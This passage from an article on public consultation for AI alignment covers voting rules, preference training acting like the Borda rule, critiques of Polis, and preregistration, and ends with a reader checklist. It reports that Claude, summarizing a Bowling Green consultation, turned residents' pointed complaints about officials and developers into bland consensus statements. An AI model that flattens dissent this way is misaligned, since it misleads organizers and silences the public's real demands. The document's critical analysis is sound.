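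The method may also rank an option lower after some voters move it up in their rankings, because their change can make the method switch to a different rule. This was rare in Berker and colleagues' experiments, but they prove that no method can rule it out if it treats voters alike and responds symmetrically when everyone reverses their ranking. An organizer who can forecast the votes can also forecast which rule the method will choose, and adjust the list of acceptable rules. It therefore seems better to use the method to check whether the official rule is unusually unstable than to let it choose the rule.

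### No rule is neutral

None of these remedies produces a neutral rule. Classic results in social choice theory show that no method of combining rankings can have every property people reasonably want, so any rule will lack at least one of them.

Developers who skip the vote and train a model on people's choices between responses may still be using a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a standard version of this training contains one. Under idealized conditions, it ranks responses by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, a method known as the Borda rule. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each alternative, so A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins only 40% of its comparisons against A but all of them against C, an average of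 70%, so the training favours B. Supporters of the rule would call B a good compromise, while critics say the rule rewards bland answers.

Connor objects to the search for consensus itself. Polis uses an algorithm to find consensus in votes, while others believe people can reach it only by talking to each other. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his group had stopped using Polis after one trial, partly because it found "consensus" in unrelated statements. Connor argues that Polis's developers treat political conflict as hiding an existing agreement, when conflict is an essential part of democracy. She thinks this creates "illusions of consensus" that make it harder for people to make demands on those in power.

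In the Bowling Green experiment, for example, one of Claude's six statements was that everyone wants "a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' own most popular statements were more pointed. Residents voted 509 to 23 that officials with links to a project should not vote on it, and 143 to 4 that too many developers with a financial interest were "calling the shots". In a consultation about chatbots, a model could similarly turn "the company should stop keeping my conversations" into "we all value privacy".

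Six statements from one experiment are little evidence about models in general, and Connor doesn't claim that they are typical. Her comparison suggests that Polis's vote count isn't the main problem in this case, because the complaints about officials and developers did well in the vote and disappeared only when Claude summarized the comments and wrote new ones. So a consensus score can show conflict between the public and a powerful organization, but it is much worse at showing conflict within the public, because a statement that divides the groups scores badly by design.

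Preregistration is useful even if the rule isn't neutral, because it lets people see which rule the organizer chose and when. If the votes are public, someone who thinks rule A ignores the smaller group can apply rule B to the same votes and publish the result. If the organizer had picked a rule privately after the vote, that person might not know there was a choice to object to.

This reply works only if people can contest the rule, and most participants lack the time or training to recalculate a vote. The plan should therefore explain in plain language whom the rule favours, for example that rule A lets a statement pass even if most of the smaller group rejects it. Someone outside the developer should collect objections before voting opens and publish the answers. The report can also say that "75% of participants agreed" instead of claiming a consensus, and list the most divisive statements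 next to the most popular ones.

### Is preregistration worth the effort?

Some researchers doubt that preregistration does much good in any field. In *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test is informative only if it fits the theory it is meant to test. Preregistering a badly fitting test doesn't improve the fit, and they see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead to better theories.

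Their argument applies to public input too. Registering a misleading question won't make the answers more meaningful, and registering a 70% threshold won't make it a better measure of what the public wants. But even if registration doesn't improve anyone's theories, it can still stop an organizer from choosing the rules after seeing the votes.

The evidence on whether registration works is mixed. Drug trials are a useful comparison because their sponsors also have a stake in the results. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study by Oostrom (2022), which found that registration requirements reduced bias in favour of sponsors. They also cite an unpublished study that found no evidence that medical journals' registration requirements had changed the pattern of results around significance cut-offs. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that the share of positive results was no lower in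 preregistered studies, as described earlier. Together with the economics results, this suggests that registration helps mainly when the plan is detailed, and the medical journals show that someone also has to enforce the plan.

Registration can also give readers false confidence. Brodeur and colleagues believe that many economists trust a study more just because it is registered. A developer could exploit this by putting a registration number on a report whose plan contains almost no detail. Readers can protect themselves by giving no credit for the number alone.

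A public plan also helps critics find problems in a paper. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a blog post about a psychology paper on dishonesty, presents preregistration as a success in this case because it revealed problems with the paper. The plans for all four of the paper's studies were public, but the blogger looked only at the first study, and even that took some effort.

Practice may also be improving. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies, which found that plans became more specific between 2017 and 2020 and that researchers followed them more closely. Even so, 65% of those studies contained undisclosed changes to their plans.

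### A checklist for readers

A reader with time for only one check should compare the results in the report's summary with those the organizer promised in the plan. A single warning sign doesn't prove that anyone steered the result, but the organizer should be able to explain it.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did a third party date the plan before the first vote? | The report gives a registration number but not the date when voting began |
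| Could two strangers get the same results from the plan and the votes? | The plan uses terms like "broad support" without a number |
| Does the report include every result the plan promised? | A registered result is missing or appears only in an appendix |
| Does the report label results that the plan didn't promise? | An unplanned finding is in the headline |
| Does the report list every change to the plan? | It mentions "minor adjustments" without showing their effect |
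| How many votes and pilots did the organizer run? | There is no public list, or some entries have no results |
| What did the organizer know about the likely answers? | It had polls or simulations on the same statements and didn't publish them |
| Who chose the counting rule, and when? | The developer chose it after reading the statements |
| Do the main conclusions survive another reasonable rule? | The report gives results under only one rule |
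| Can readers see what participants disagreed about? | The report lists only points of consensus |
| Did the developer say beforehand what it would do with each result? | Its reasons for refusing a change first appear after the vote |
| Has anyone independent compared the report with the plan? | The checker needs the developer's permission to publish |
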